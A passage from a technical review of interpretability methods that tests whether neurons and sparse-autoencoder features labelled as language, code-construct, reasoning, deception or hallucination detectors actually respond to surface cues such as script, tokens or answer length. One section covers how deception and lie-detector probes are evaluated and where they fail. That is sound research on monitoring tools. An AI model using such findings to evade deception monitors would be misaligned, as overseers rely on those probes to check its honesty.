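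Romanised text is also rare in training data, so the neurons might fail to respond because the model doesn't recognise the language. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate both versions into English and scoring the results by their similarity to a reference translation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did nearly as well on romanised Russian as on Cyrillic (0.67 against 0.75), but much worse on romanised Hindi (0.42 against 0.72) and very badly on romanised Japanese (0.14 against 0.67). For Japanese, the neurons' failure to respond is therefore weak evidence about what they represent. Russian is a much better test, and its two lists of neurons still had little in common.

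Serbian avoids the problem of rare text because people regularly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, which correspond almost exactly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) recorded which SAE features were active in Gemma-3-27B at the end of 300 sentences. The features for the same sentence in the two Serbian scripts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for Serbian and Russian translations, both in Cyrillic. Changing the language therefore changed the active features more than changing the script did. In the earlier *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), which used 30 sets of sentences, the similarity between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.65 in the largest.

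These results are compatible with those of Verma and colleagues, because Karne counted every active feature, not just the language-specific ones. The autoencoders in the larger study use about 10 to 20 features at a time. If 15 are active for each version of a sentence, a similarity of 0.73 means that only two or three differ, and those could include the features that identify the language.

Karne also tested features whose labels describe content and that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to fire on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also failed to fire on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin letters. Since the words and meaning are identical, this last difference must come from the script or the tokens.

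### How the ranking method changes the result

Whether a model appears to have neurons for a language also depends on how researchers rank them. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by the average size of

$$a_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ the model's prediction error. This product estimates how much the error would change if the activation were zero. They set the top neurons for Chinese or English to zero and measured whether the error rose more on that language than on the other.

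Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons produced no statistically detectable difference in harm between the two languages in 12 of the 17. One possible reason is that many of these models learned mostly from English text, so the neurons that matter for English also matter for other languages. Tang and colleagues similarly found only 836 English neurons in the large Llama 2 model, but about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages.

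In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fired on one language than on the other. With this ranking, the result was significant for Chinese in seven models and for English in seven. The apparent difference between the languages therefore depends on whether the ranking measures a neuron's effect or its activity. The test set had only 12 sentences per language, so some of the non-significant results may reflect a lack of data. Chinese and English also use different scripts, so even the consistent result for Chinese does not show that the neurons represent the languages rather than their scripts.

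The audit tests surface form more clearly for neurons that respond most strongly to numbers of a certain size. Wu and colleagues wrote the numbers 1 to 40 as digits and as words and correlated each neuron's responses to the two forms. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, so many of these number neurons must respond to something more general than digit tokens. Most of the Qwen models had lower correlations, down to 0.01 in one case, so the same search can find fairly general number neurons in one model and digit detectors in another.

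### Adding the cue without the concept

The reverse test inserts a suspected cue into text where the concept is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied it to SAE features that seemed to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text, but the solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$ between reasoning texts and general web text. Cohen's $d$ is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation.

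For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into 64-token web texts. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or adding short phrases. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active.

This range includes small effects, with a $d$ as low as 0.2. If the activations follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 means that a random text with the inserted tokens activates the feature more than a random text without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tokens had no effect. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by the insertion method that worked best, which raises the count. Still, inserting a handful of tokens into text that contains no reasoning had a large effect, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, on 23% to 66% of the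 features in the main experiments.

A feature that fires on an inserted "therefore" may respond to more than that word. Because "therefore" usually signals an argument, a feature for reasoning might respond to it briefly before the rest of the text shows that there is no argument. Still, the test shows that the token is enough to activate the feature, which is a good reason not to treat activation alone as evidence of reasoning.

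The percentages may not apply to neurons, because autoencoder training may favour simple cues. Ma and colleagues explain this by the training penalty on the total size of the active features. Suppose a cue contributes 1.0 along one direction, and the rest of the reasoning has the same overall length but is spread over 100 other directions, with 0.1 along each. If the penalty lowers every contribution by 0.2 and sets negative results to zero, 0.8 of the cue remains and the rest of the reasoning disappears. MLP neurons are not subject to this penalty, so a researcher would have to repeat the insertion test on them.

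Some tasks need only features tied to particular tokens. In Bias in Bios, which involves predicting people's occupations from short biographies, removing token-level features is enough to remove the gender cues. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents gender beyond words such as "she" and "his".

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that the inserted tokens had not activated. For each feature, a language model proposed an explanation, wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they should no longer activate it. This combines both tests, and none of the features passed. The standard was strict, however, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples, and almost any imperfect detector has some. Running the same procedure on features with well-established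 meanings would show how many of those could pass.

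## Generated prompts that separate a word from its role

Inserting "therefore" into a web page is a fair test of a reasoning feature only if the page contains no reasoning, which someone has to judge. In a programming language, a parser can always determine a word's role from the grammar. For example, "for" starts a loop in the Python line `for price in prices:` but does nothing in the comment `# wait for the server`.

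*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) used generated prompts to study a small code model with eight layers. It compared units' responses to whole constructs, such as loops, with their responses to the same keywords in strings, comments, names and dictionary keys. In layer 5, at the strictest threshold, 32 of the 55 units for loops, conditions and similar statements did not respond to the keyword alone, while all 36 units for built-in names such as "len" responded to the name alone. However, Wilam read the activations at the last token of each prompt, which could be a closing bracket in one set and a word in the other, so some of the units may have responded to how the prompt ended.

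In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam avoids this problem by reading the neurons at the keyword. The design also addresses position, length, names and nearby code, which makes it the most complete attempt so far to control several surface correlates at once.

### Three sets of prompts

The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons. Wilam built prompts for 188 Python constructs, each of them either a piece of grammar or a built-in name. For the "for" loop, a program generated three sets:

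- Set A contains loops, so "for" has the role under study.
- Set B contains the same word in a string, a comment or a longer name such as "for_sale". A smaller share of the prompts use "for" in its other grammatical role, the comprehension.
- Set C is ordinary code, the same for every construct. It serves as a yardstick, because it gives each neuron's usual average and spread.

Wilam reads the neurons at the first token of the construct, which is "for" in this case. The score of neuron $j$ is

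$$s_j = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \frac{a_{ij} - \mu_{j,c(i)}}{\sigma_{j,c(i)}} \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \frac{a_{ij} - \mu_{j,c(i)}}{\sigma_{j,c(i)}}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the kind of position that "for" occupies in prompt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the neuron's average and standard deviation at that kind of position in set C. There are 20 kinds of position, defined by the token's class and which fifth of the prompt it is in.

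Averaging over set A reduces the effects of individual prompts and keeps what the loops have in common. Subtracting the average over set B removes the response to the word itself, much as a control task does for a probe. Subtracting $\mu$ removes the neuron's usual activation at that position in a prompt, so a neuron that responds to position doesn't score higher just because the word appears early or late. Dividing by $\sigma$ puts the score in units of the neuron's usual spread, so a score of 2 means that its response to the loop exceeds its response to the word alone by $2\sigma$.

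The table applies the formula to four invented neurons, with "for" at the same kind of position in every prompt.

| What the neuron responds to | Average, set A | Average, set B | Usual spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "for" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "For" loops | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| "For" loops, but it varies widely in all code | 30 | 28 | 20 | 0.1 |
| The first word of any statement | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

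The last neuron is a surface neuron with a high score. OpenCoder processes text from left to right, so at the word "for" only the earlier text can indicate that a loop is starting. One clear sign is that "for" begins a statement, which happens less often in set B.

If statement-start neurons made up most of the lists, "for", "while", "return" and other statements would share many of their neurons. Wilam grouped the constructs by how many neurons they share, and the groups matched categories such as exception classes and built-in functions but did not separate statements from expressions. This is evidence against statement-start neurons making up much of the lists, though some could still be on them.

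### Drawing the surroundings, twice

Putting every loop into the same template would be simpler, but the result would apply only to that template. Also, if every loop followed the line `total = 0`, a neuron still responding to that line would score well unless set B contained the line too. Passages of real code don't share a template, but their properties are unknown, the model may have seen them in training, and they have no matching set B to subtract.

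Wilam's generator instead draws the surroundings at measured rates. Wilam measured how often different names, values, levels of nesting and nearby statements occur in 253,398 public Python files. The generator uses these rates for both sets A and B and logs every draw. Like balanced sampling, this is meant to make the surroundings equally common in both sets, but it also keeps them close to ordinary code. The match is only approximate, because the generator gives equal shares to three levels of nesting and to three amounts of extra code, whatever their real frequencies. OpenCoder also learned from 607 programming languages, so Python's rates may not be typical of the code it learned from.

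Each construct has eight basic shapes. For example, one loop shape counts through a range of numbers and another exits early. Each shape appears in 90 different surroundings, so sets A and B have 720 prompts each.

The generator then produces both sets a second time, with the same shapes and new surroundings. This gives two scores for every neuron, and the disagreement between the two lists of scores is the noise unit:

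$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the lists. The median similarity was 0.986, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.17. A difference of less than one noise unit is no larger than the effect of changing the names and nearby code. But the unit excludes variation between shapes, because both draws use the same eight. Wilam found it too small for confidence intervals and calculated those by resampling the shapes.

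### Loops, comprehensions and two tokens for one word

In Python, "for" can start a loop or appear in a comprehension such as `[p * 2 for p in prices]`, which builds a list within a single expression. The loop can start with either of two tokens, because an indented "for" includes the space before it and a "for" at the start of an unindented line does not. The model's input vectors for these two tokens are as unrelated as those of two random tokens.

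For each construct, Wilam kept the 7,373 neurons with the highest scores (the top 5%) and measured what share of one list was also on another. Two random lists would share 5%. The lists from the two draws for the "for" loop share 87%, so 87% is about the most that any comparison could reach. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) gives the median overlap for all pairs of constructs.

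| Lists compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The same loops, drawn twice | 0.872 |
| Indented loops and unindented loops (one role, two tokens) | 0.494 |
| Loops and comprehensions (one word, two roles) | 0.250–0.266 |
| Median pair of constructs | 0.130 |
| Random lists | 0.050 |

If the neurons followed the word regardless of its role, loops and comprehensions would have nearly the same list, and if they followed the role regardless of the token, so would indented and unindented loops. The ceiling for comparing indented and unindented loops is 0.84, slightly lower than for the other comparison because each list comes from fewer prompts. Neither overlap comes close to its ceiling, so Wilam concludes that the model represents "for" as neither a token nor a role. The result for "if" is similar, with an overlap of 0.266 between its use as a statement and its use inside an expression.

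Two features of set B lower the overlap between the two roles. It removes neurons that respond to "for" everywhere, so pure word neurons should not be on either list. It also includes some comprehensions. Across the 18 constructs whose word has a second role, prompts that use the word in that role make up about 19% of set B on average. A neuron that responds equally to loops and comprehensions, but not to comments or strings, therefore loses about a fifth of its loop score. However, loops and comprehensions both go through a collection item by item, so some of their shared neurons may respond to that rather than to the word.

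The comparison of the two tokens is also confounded. An indented loop is inside a function or method and an unindented one is not, so the token always changes with its surroundings. No prompt could separate them, because the spelling rules don't allow the other two combinations. Some of the neurons that appear on only one list may be responding to the function around the loop rather than to the token.

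An overlap of 0.494 also describes only the list as a whole. Half of the neurons could be pure role neurons that respond to loops at either token, while the rest respond at only one. The roughly 3,600 neurons on both lists are the best candidates for loop neurons, especially those absent from the comprehension list.

The median of 0.130 is a more realistic baseline than chance, but 143 of the 169 constructs in these comparisons are built-in names, so it is weak evidence of how many neurons two unrelated keywords share.

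The two tokens' lists became more alike during training. The overlap for the loop rose from 44% of its ceiling after 4 billion tokens of training text to 59% after 2 trillion. Overlap rose for all twelve constructs whose keyword has two tokens, and ended between 44% and 71% of the ceiling.

### What the checks restrict

Wilam ran nine checks on the prompts and the model. Two of them tested whether the scores could come from chance, one by shuffling the labels of sets A and B and the other by comparing two halves of the same set. Only 31 constructs had the data for these tests, and all of them passed. The real scores were typically 10.7 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and 12.8 times that of the split-half scores. These tests rule out sampling noise and effects of the arithmetic, but they cannot rule out a surface correlate.

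In one check of surface correlates, Wilam reweighted the logged surroundings to different proportions. The scores moved by a median of 2.34 noise units and stayed within one unit for only 4 of the 188 constructs. The noise unit is small, and the new scores still resembled the old ones (median cosine 0.91). But the surroundings clearly affect the scores, so a list of loop neurons describes the model's response in one mix of code.

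Wilam also lengthened the prompts by adding code before the construct. In a typical construct, 2.4% of the neurons were sensitive to this. The share exceeded 5% in eight types of statement, and reached 49% for "for" and 55% for "with". This is partly because sensitivity is measured against a baseline, the neuron's usual average and spread, which changes when the extra code moves the keyword into a later fifth of the prompt. With the baseline held fixed, the shares fell to 31% for "for" and 40% for "with".

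This matters because sets A and B differ in how much code precedes the word. Among the prompts for the word "for", 240 of the 720 in set A have no extra code, compared with 175 in set B. Wilam argues that the yardstick removes the imbalance by comparing each position with others of the same kind. That works if the amount of preceding code changes only a neuron's usual activation, but not if it also changes the neuron's response to the loop.

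**Nearby code.** The design allowed the share of prompts with a given accompanying construct to differ by at most 15 percentage points between sets A and B. All eight statements that can contain other code exceeded this limit, with largest differences of 19 to 68 points. For example, every out-of-role prompt for `while` contains a comparison, such as `x > 3`, but only 69% of the real `while` loops do. Wilam could correct the mismatch for only two statements, `for` and `with`. The correction moved their scores by 2.95 and 5.50 noise units, respectively. The neuron list for `for` hardly changed, but the old and new lists for `with` shared only 77% of their neurons.

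A related problem led to a false finding. In the drift study, Wilam followed neurons that left a construct's list during training and found that they tended to start responding to constructs that shared a token with it, at 1.4 to 1.8 times the chance rate. However, some of those tokens appeared in only one of the two sets, such as "range", which was in some of the loops but not in the out-of-role prompts. When Wilam excluded such cases, the rate fell below chance. The word "range" comes after "for" in a loop, so it can affect the activation at "for" only through earlier code or through neurons that anticipate it. Still, the result shows that one unmatched word can produce a pattern even in a design meant to prevent this.

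The lists also depend on what counts as ordinary behaviour. With fewer than 20 kinds of position, the typical overlap with the original lists was between 0.73 and 0.87, usually lower than the overlap expected from redrawing the prompts. Whether a neuron near the cut-off counts as a loop neuron therefore depends on how ordinary code is defined.

### Removing the neurons

For 16 constructs, the grammar fixes the next token at certain points, such as the colon at the end of `for price in prices:`. Wilam set each construct's listed neurons to zero and measured the model's prediction error at these points. At the end of training, the error rose by a median of 0.40 nats more than when Wilam zeroed random sets of the same size. This means the model assigned the correct token about a third less probability than it did with a random set zeroed. The error rose more than the random average for 14 of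 the 16 constructs, but it rose more than for all 320 random sets for only 8.

The listed neurons therefore help the model predict code, but the experiment removes 5% of the network at once, so it cannot show what any single neuron contributes. It also does not test whether the neurons respond to the word's role or to the word itself, since a neuron that merely recognised "for" could also help predict the colon.

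An earlier experiment in *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) is closer to such a test. It removed units from one layer of a different code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and tested whether this hurt predictions more when a keyword had its role than when it did not. It clearly did for "import", "try", "while" and "assert". The effect for the keyword "for" was in the expected direction but small, and with "break", removing random units had a larger selective effect than removing the chosen ones. The study still read activations at the last token, so the chosen units may not have been the best ones.

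The lists in OpenCoder also keep changing during training. Only 14% of the neurons on a typical list at 84 billion tokens were still there at 2 trillion. Removing the neurons on the old list from the final model raised the error by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Predictions at the fixed points had hardly changed between the two stages, so other neurons had taken over the role of the old ones. Calling a neuron a loop neuron may therefore be correct for only part of training.

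Linear probes show none of this. Wilam trained them on the residual stream to separate set A from set B, and their median accuracy was 0.998 at the first checkpoint and 0.999 at the end. At least 145 of the 164 constructs reached 0.99. Because nearly all the scores are close to the maximum, accuracy is no use for ranking the constructs or tracking changes over training. Probes also separated loops from comprehensions almost perfectly, although the two share a quarter of their listed neurons. A probe may be able to separate set A from set B using only a quotation mark before the word.

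One author conducted all of these studies, and the neuron lists come from a single training run of one model. For a second model, Pythia-1.4B, Wilam reports only a preliminary check of whether "for" and the other keywords appear as the same token in both sets. In OpenCoder, 19 of the 188 constructs failed this check, including function and class definitions, so not every construct can be tested, even with an exact grammar.

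### Concepts that no grammar defines

In ordinary language, the closest equivalent of a word's role is its sense. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took sentences in which human annotators had marked the sense of each word. They chose 407 words with two distinct senses, such as "bank", and measured how similar neuron activations were between uses of the same word in different senses, and between synonyms used in the same sense. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word than for synonyms. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

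This seems to contradict the results for Python, where a shared role produced more overlap than a shared word. But Wilam subtracts the response to the word before comparing activations, while Ait Hou and Hwa compare them directly. Synonyms also differ in more than spelling, whereas the two "for" tokens are the same keyword. The word's influence weakened in later layers. In the four smaller models for which Ait Hou and Hwa published counts, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer responded very differently to a word's two senses, so a search for neurons that follow meaning would find few.

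A politician neuron would be harder to test. A researcher can easily write an out-of-role set for surnames, with "brown" as a colour and "May" as a month. But being a politician is a fact about a person, not about a word's place in a sentence. Arnold Schwarzenegger was governor of California, and no parser can determine whether his name in a film review belongs in set A or set B.

Deception has no particular word to hold constant. The sentence "I never saw the letter" can be honest or deceptive, depending on what the speaker believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that labelling a model's output as strategic deception requires claims about its beliefs and goals. When a prompt tells a model to play a dishonest character, it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive or is just following instructions. A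 prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is honest. Because of these ambiguities, two careful researchers could disagree about whether the same text belongs in the honest or the deceptive set.

Researchers can still build partial equivalents of set B. *Position* (2026) describes tests of existing deception probes on texts that contain falsehoods not meant to deceive, such as sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game and an actor rehearsing a line. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive.

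von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, reversed the usual link between truth and obedience. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. Two further tests made false answers more likely than true ones or gave the model a persona with a false belief. Each of the eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception failed at least one of the three tests.

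To label their data, von Klinski and colleagues counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. Others may reject this definition because it counts a conspiracy theorist played by the model as a liar. The arithmetic test does not depend on the definition, because everyone agrees that 7 + 6 is 13. A researcher can use clear cases like this to show that a probe or neuron follows a surface correlate, even if nobody can define the concept exactly.

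## Repeating the selection and removing the neurons

Several groups have looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. These can be easier to label than lies, because trivia answers can be checked against an answer key, while it can be hard to decide whether a model is lying. Some groups have also tested the neurons they found by repeating the selection on new data and by removing the neurons. A neuron that follows a surface correlate can pass both tests, as the question-mark neuron would in the quiz example.

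### The search for hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers per question and kept 1,000 questions the model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, leaving out refusals such as "I don't know". They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not weaken the signal.

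They measured each neuron by its contribution to its layer's output. If $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ the vector of its output weights and $h$ the layer's whole output, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert a_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A value of 0.02 means the neuron adds a vector 2% as long as the layer's whole output. For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged this value over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They then trained an L1 probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the answer tokens of true answers. This discourages the probe from using neurons that fire on any answer or throughout any response. The neurons with positive weights, at most 0.35 per 1,000, are the "H-Neurons".

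The table shows the probes' average accuracy across the six models. Guessing would give 50%. For comparison, Gao and colleagues also trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Questions | Hallucination neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Invented people and things | 80.9% | 62.3% |

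The selected neurons did better than random neurons in every case except for the smaller Llama model on invented things, where they scored 43.1% and random neurons scored 50.6%.

This advantage may exist only for small sets. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, ran a similar search in four models that answered medical questions. Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than 50, and the two performed about equally well in sets of 300.

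### Repeating the selection

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma, which have 348,160 neurons each. Unlike Gao and colleagues, the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers and kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones. The detection result replicated. Probes using two to nine neurons reached an AUROC between 0.61 (MedGemma on NQ-Open) and 0.97 (Gemma on BioASQ).

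The researchers then applied five diagnostics: correlation with unselected neurons, resampling, a change of penalty, overlap across datasets and models, and ablation. The table shows the first three for Gemma.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard similarity between resampled lists | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
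| Also at the top with an L2 penalty | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For each selected neuron, the researchers found the unselected neuron whose contributions correlated with it most strongly. The correlation exceeded 0.7 for 19 of the 22, so most of them had a close substitute. The study does not report how often this happens for random neurons, which would be a helpful comparison. The contribution measure may also raise the correlations, because it divides the contributions of all neurons in a layer by the same number.

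L1 selections are unstable partly because some neurons carry nearly the same information. Suppose three neurons are identical and the probe must put a total weight of 3 on them. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights, so it is 3 however the probe divides the total. The L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, so it is 9 if one neuron has all the weight and 3 if they share it equally. With L1, small random differences in the sample can therefore determine which of several nearly identical neurons the probe keeps.

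The researchers randomly resampled the original training set five times, allowing repeats, and ran the selection on each new set. The resulting neuron lists had similarities of 0.45 to 0.69, which means that two lists of equal length share about 62% to 82% of their neurons. The researchers treat any similarity below 0.7 as a warning sign.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar number. They trained probes for five models in six subject areas, repeated each selection with five random seeds, and took an average similarity of 0.467 as confirmation of a real signal. Both readings are partly right. Two random lists of ten neurons from Gemma would almost never share a neuron, so the search is detecting something consistent, but it does not find the same set of neurons every time.

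With an L2 penalty instead of L1, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed at the top of the ranking. This would be expected if there were groups of similar neurons. If 100 similar neurons split a weight of 3 equally, each gets 0.03 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.1, even though the group may matter more to the probe.

How researchers measure activity can change the list just as much. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons twice, once by contribution and once by the gate's output alone. The probes were almost equally accurate, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

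**Overlap across datasets.** In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none, so no neuron was on all three. But the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ questions. Different neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal, whether that signal is falsehood or something correlated with it.

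Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. That makes it a good candidate for further study, but the researchers did not test removing it alone.

### Removing the neurons

The study ablated the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero, then measured the model's accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds. It also zeroed the same number of random neurons from the same layers and, in another condition, doubled the selected neurons' activations.

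| | Unchanged | Selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

On TriviaQA, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while zeroing random ones lowered it by 1.4. Only the difference of 1.0 point, or five questions in 500, is specific to the selected neurons. The study reports a significant effect (p < 0.001), but that result comes from comparing zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention. The study did not test whether the extra 1.0 point could be due to chance.

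The BioASQ result is harder to interpret. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while zeroing random neurons raised it by 1.8, so two thirds of the 2.7-point gap comes from an unexplained improvement. Since zeroing random neurons can change accuracy by 1.8 points, a 0.9-point drop is weak evidence that the selected neurons have a special role.

The drop in accuracy is also odd, because removing these neurons should have made the model more accurate if they promoted false answers. The lists may have included neurons with negative weights, which are more active on true answers. Or the model may have guessed less often and refused more, which counted as a wrong answer. The study did not separate these possibilities. It also did not test other abilities, a limitation noted in the paper, so general damage to the model could explain the drop.

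Other groups found little or no specific effect on factual accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed hallucination neurons in three models, and the rate of false answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected neurons with random ones and found that the selected ones changed the output by 0.0042 more (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096).

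Gao and colleagues tested a different effect, compliance, by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models accept more false premises, follow more misleading texts and harmful instructions, and give up correct answers more often when a user objected. However, the paper reports no comparison with random neurons for this experiment. TriviaQA is also a poor dataset for testing ablation of these neurons, because Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed.

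The strongest evidence that removing such neurons can reduce errors comes from Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B for academic references and searched separately for neurons that predicted false titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the codes that identify publications). They ran an elastic-net probe on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons it selected in more than 60% of them. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold.

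Zeroing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and zeroing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Zeroing random neurons lowered these shares to 59.9% and 15.3%. The other three fields did not clearly improve. Each percentage comes from only about 100 references.

Amplifying the title neurons was less informative. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled these neurons' activations, correct titles fell to 4.7%, but correct author lists also fell to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%. This looks like general damage, and the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

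### Length, question type and rarity

The way Gao and colleagues label answers allows surface features to correlate with the labels. Each training question is one the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so it contributes to only one class, and anything that makes a question hard can predict the label. The questions they discarded, which the model sometimes gets right, would have let them compare true and false answers to the same question.

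Gao and colleagues balanced the classes and excluded refusals. Chen and colleagues also balanced the classes, and they used different topics for training and testing. None of the hallucination-neuron studies discussed here reports matching true and false answers for length, question type or the rarity of the subject.

False answers tend to be longer than true ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used length alone to detect false answers to TriviaQA questions and reached an AUROC of 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for Mistral 7B, two models that Gao and colleagues also studied. These figures use the length of the whole response and count refusals as false, so length may be a weaker predictor in Gao and colleagues' data.

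Using the same question for both classes does not remove the difference in length. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. The answers in each pair shared a question and source text, but the false answers averaged 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0.

Averaging over the answer tokens does not remove the effect of name length either. Suppose a neuron contributes 1 at every token of a name except the first, where it contributes 0. It averages 0.5 on a two-token name and 0.8 on a five-token name. If false answers contain longer names, it will look like a hallucination neuron.

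*The First Token Knows* (2026) shows how to check for this by testing whether a confidence score taken from the first token of an answer merely follows the answer's length. On TriviaQA, the score's correlation with length for a Llama model was −0.23, and −0.18 after controlling for correctness. The score was therefore still related to length among answers that were all right or all wrong. Researchers could run the same check on each hallucination neuron.

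**Question type.** Some kinds of question are easier than others, and a neuron could respond to the kind of question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave questions to a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict which ones Llama 3 8B would get wrong. The encoder had no access to Llama's activations or answers, but the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. On the dataset with the highest score, the AUROC fell to 0.58 when the training and test questions came from different subject areas. They did not use TriviaQA, NQ-Open or BioASQ, so the size of the effect on those datasets is unknown.

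Question type may also explain part of Vaddi and Vaddi's main result. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different subject areas, because their probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in others. But the answer format also differed between areas. The general questions had free-form answers, the legal ones had five options, and the moral and programming ones had two.

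In one model, a probe trained on programming questions scored 0.21 on moral ones, so it mostly ranked right answers above wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons have opposite effects in the two areas. A neuron that only tracks whether the answer is "yes" could do this if "yes" was usually wrong in one dataset and usually right in the other. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The published counts for the medical models let us estimate the problem. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. One model, PMC-LLaMA, gave false answers to 75% of the questions in a set of medical exams but only 7% in a set generated from research papers. Scoring each question only by its dataset's error rate would give an AUROC of 0.76 for this model, compared with 0.77 for the probe. Within the exam dataset alone, a probe reached only 0.56.

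The problem is smaller for Llama 3.1, where the rule would reach 0.67 and the probe reached 0.86. Still, differences between datasets may help explain why random neurons did so well in this study, since many neurons probably activate differently on exam questions than on questions about research papers.

**Rarity.** Gao and colleagues note that models struggle to recall obscure facts. A neuron that responds to rare names would therefore be more active on questions the model gets wrong, and it could predict errors on NQ-Open and BioASQ for the same reason. None of the studies tested this possibility.

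The questions about invented things are a partial control. Because their subjects are all equally unknown, rarity alone can't separate the classes. But the appropriate response to such a question is presumably to decline to answer, so a neuron could still separate the classes by distinguishing answers from refusals.

### An ablation that separates the concept from the correlate

A search can select the same wrong neuron every time. As long as the false answers are longer than the true ones, it will keep selecting a neuron that tracks length. Searches can also disagree when every neuron they find carries the concept. If 20 neurons carry it equally well and the probe keeps one at random, two searches will agree only 5% of the time.

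Ablating a surface neuron can also look like ablating a concept neuron. Suppose 80% of false answers and 20% of true ones are long. The researcher measures how much zeroing a neuron lowers the log-probability of each answer the model originally gave. The table shows results for three invented neurons.

| What the neuron does | False, long | False, short | True, long | True, short | All false | All true |
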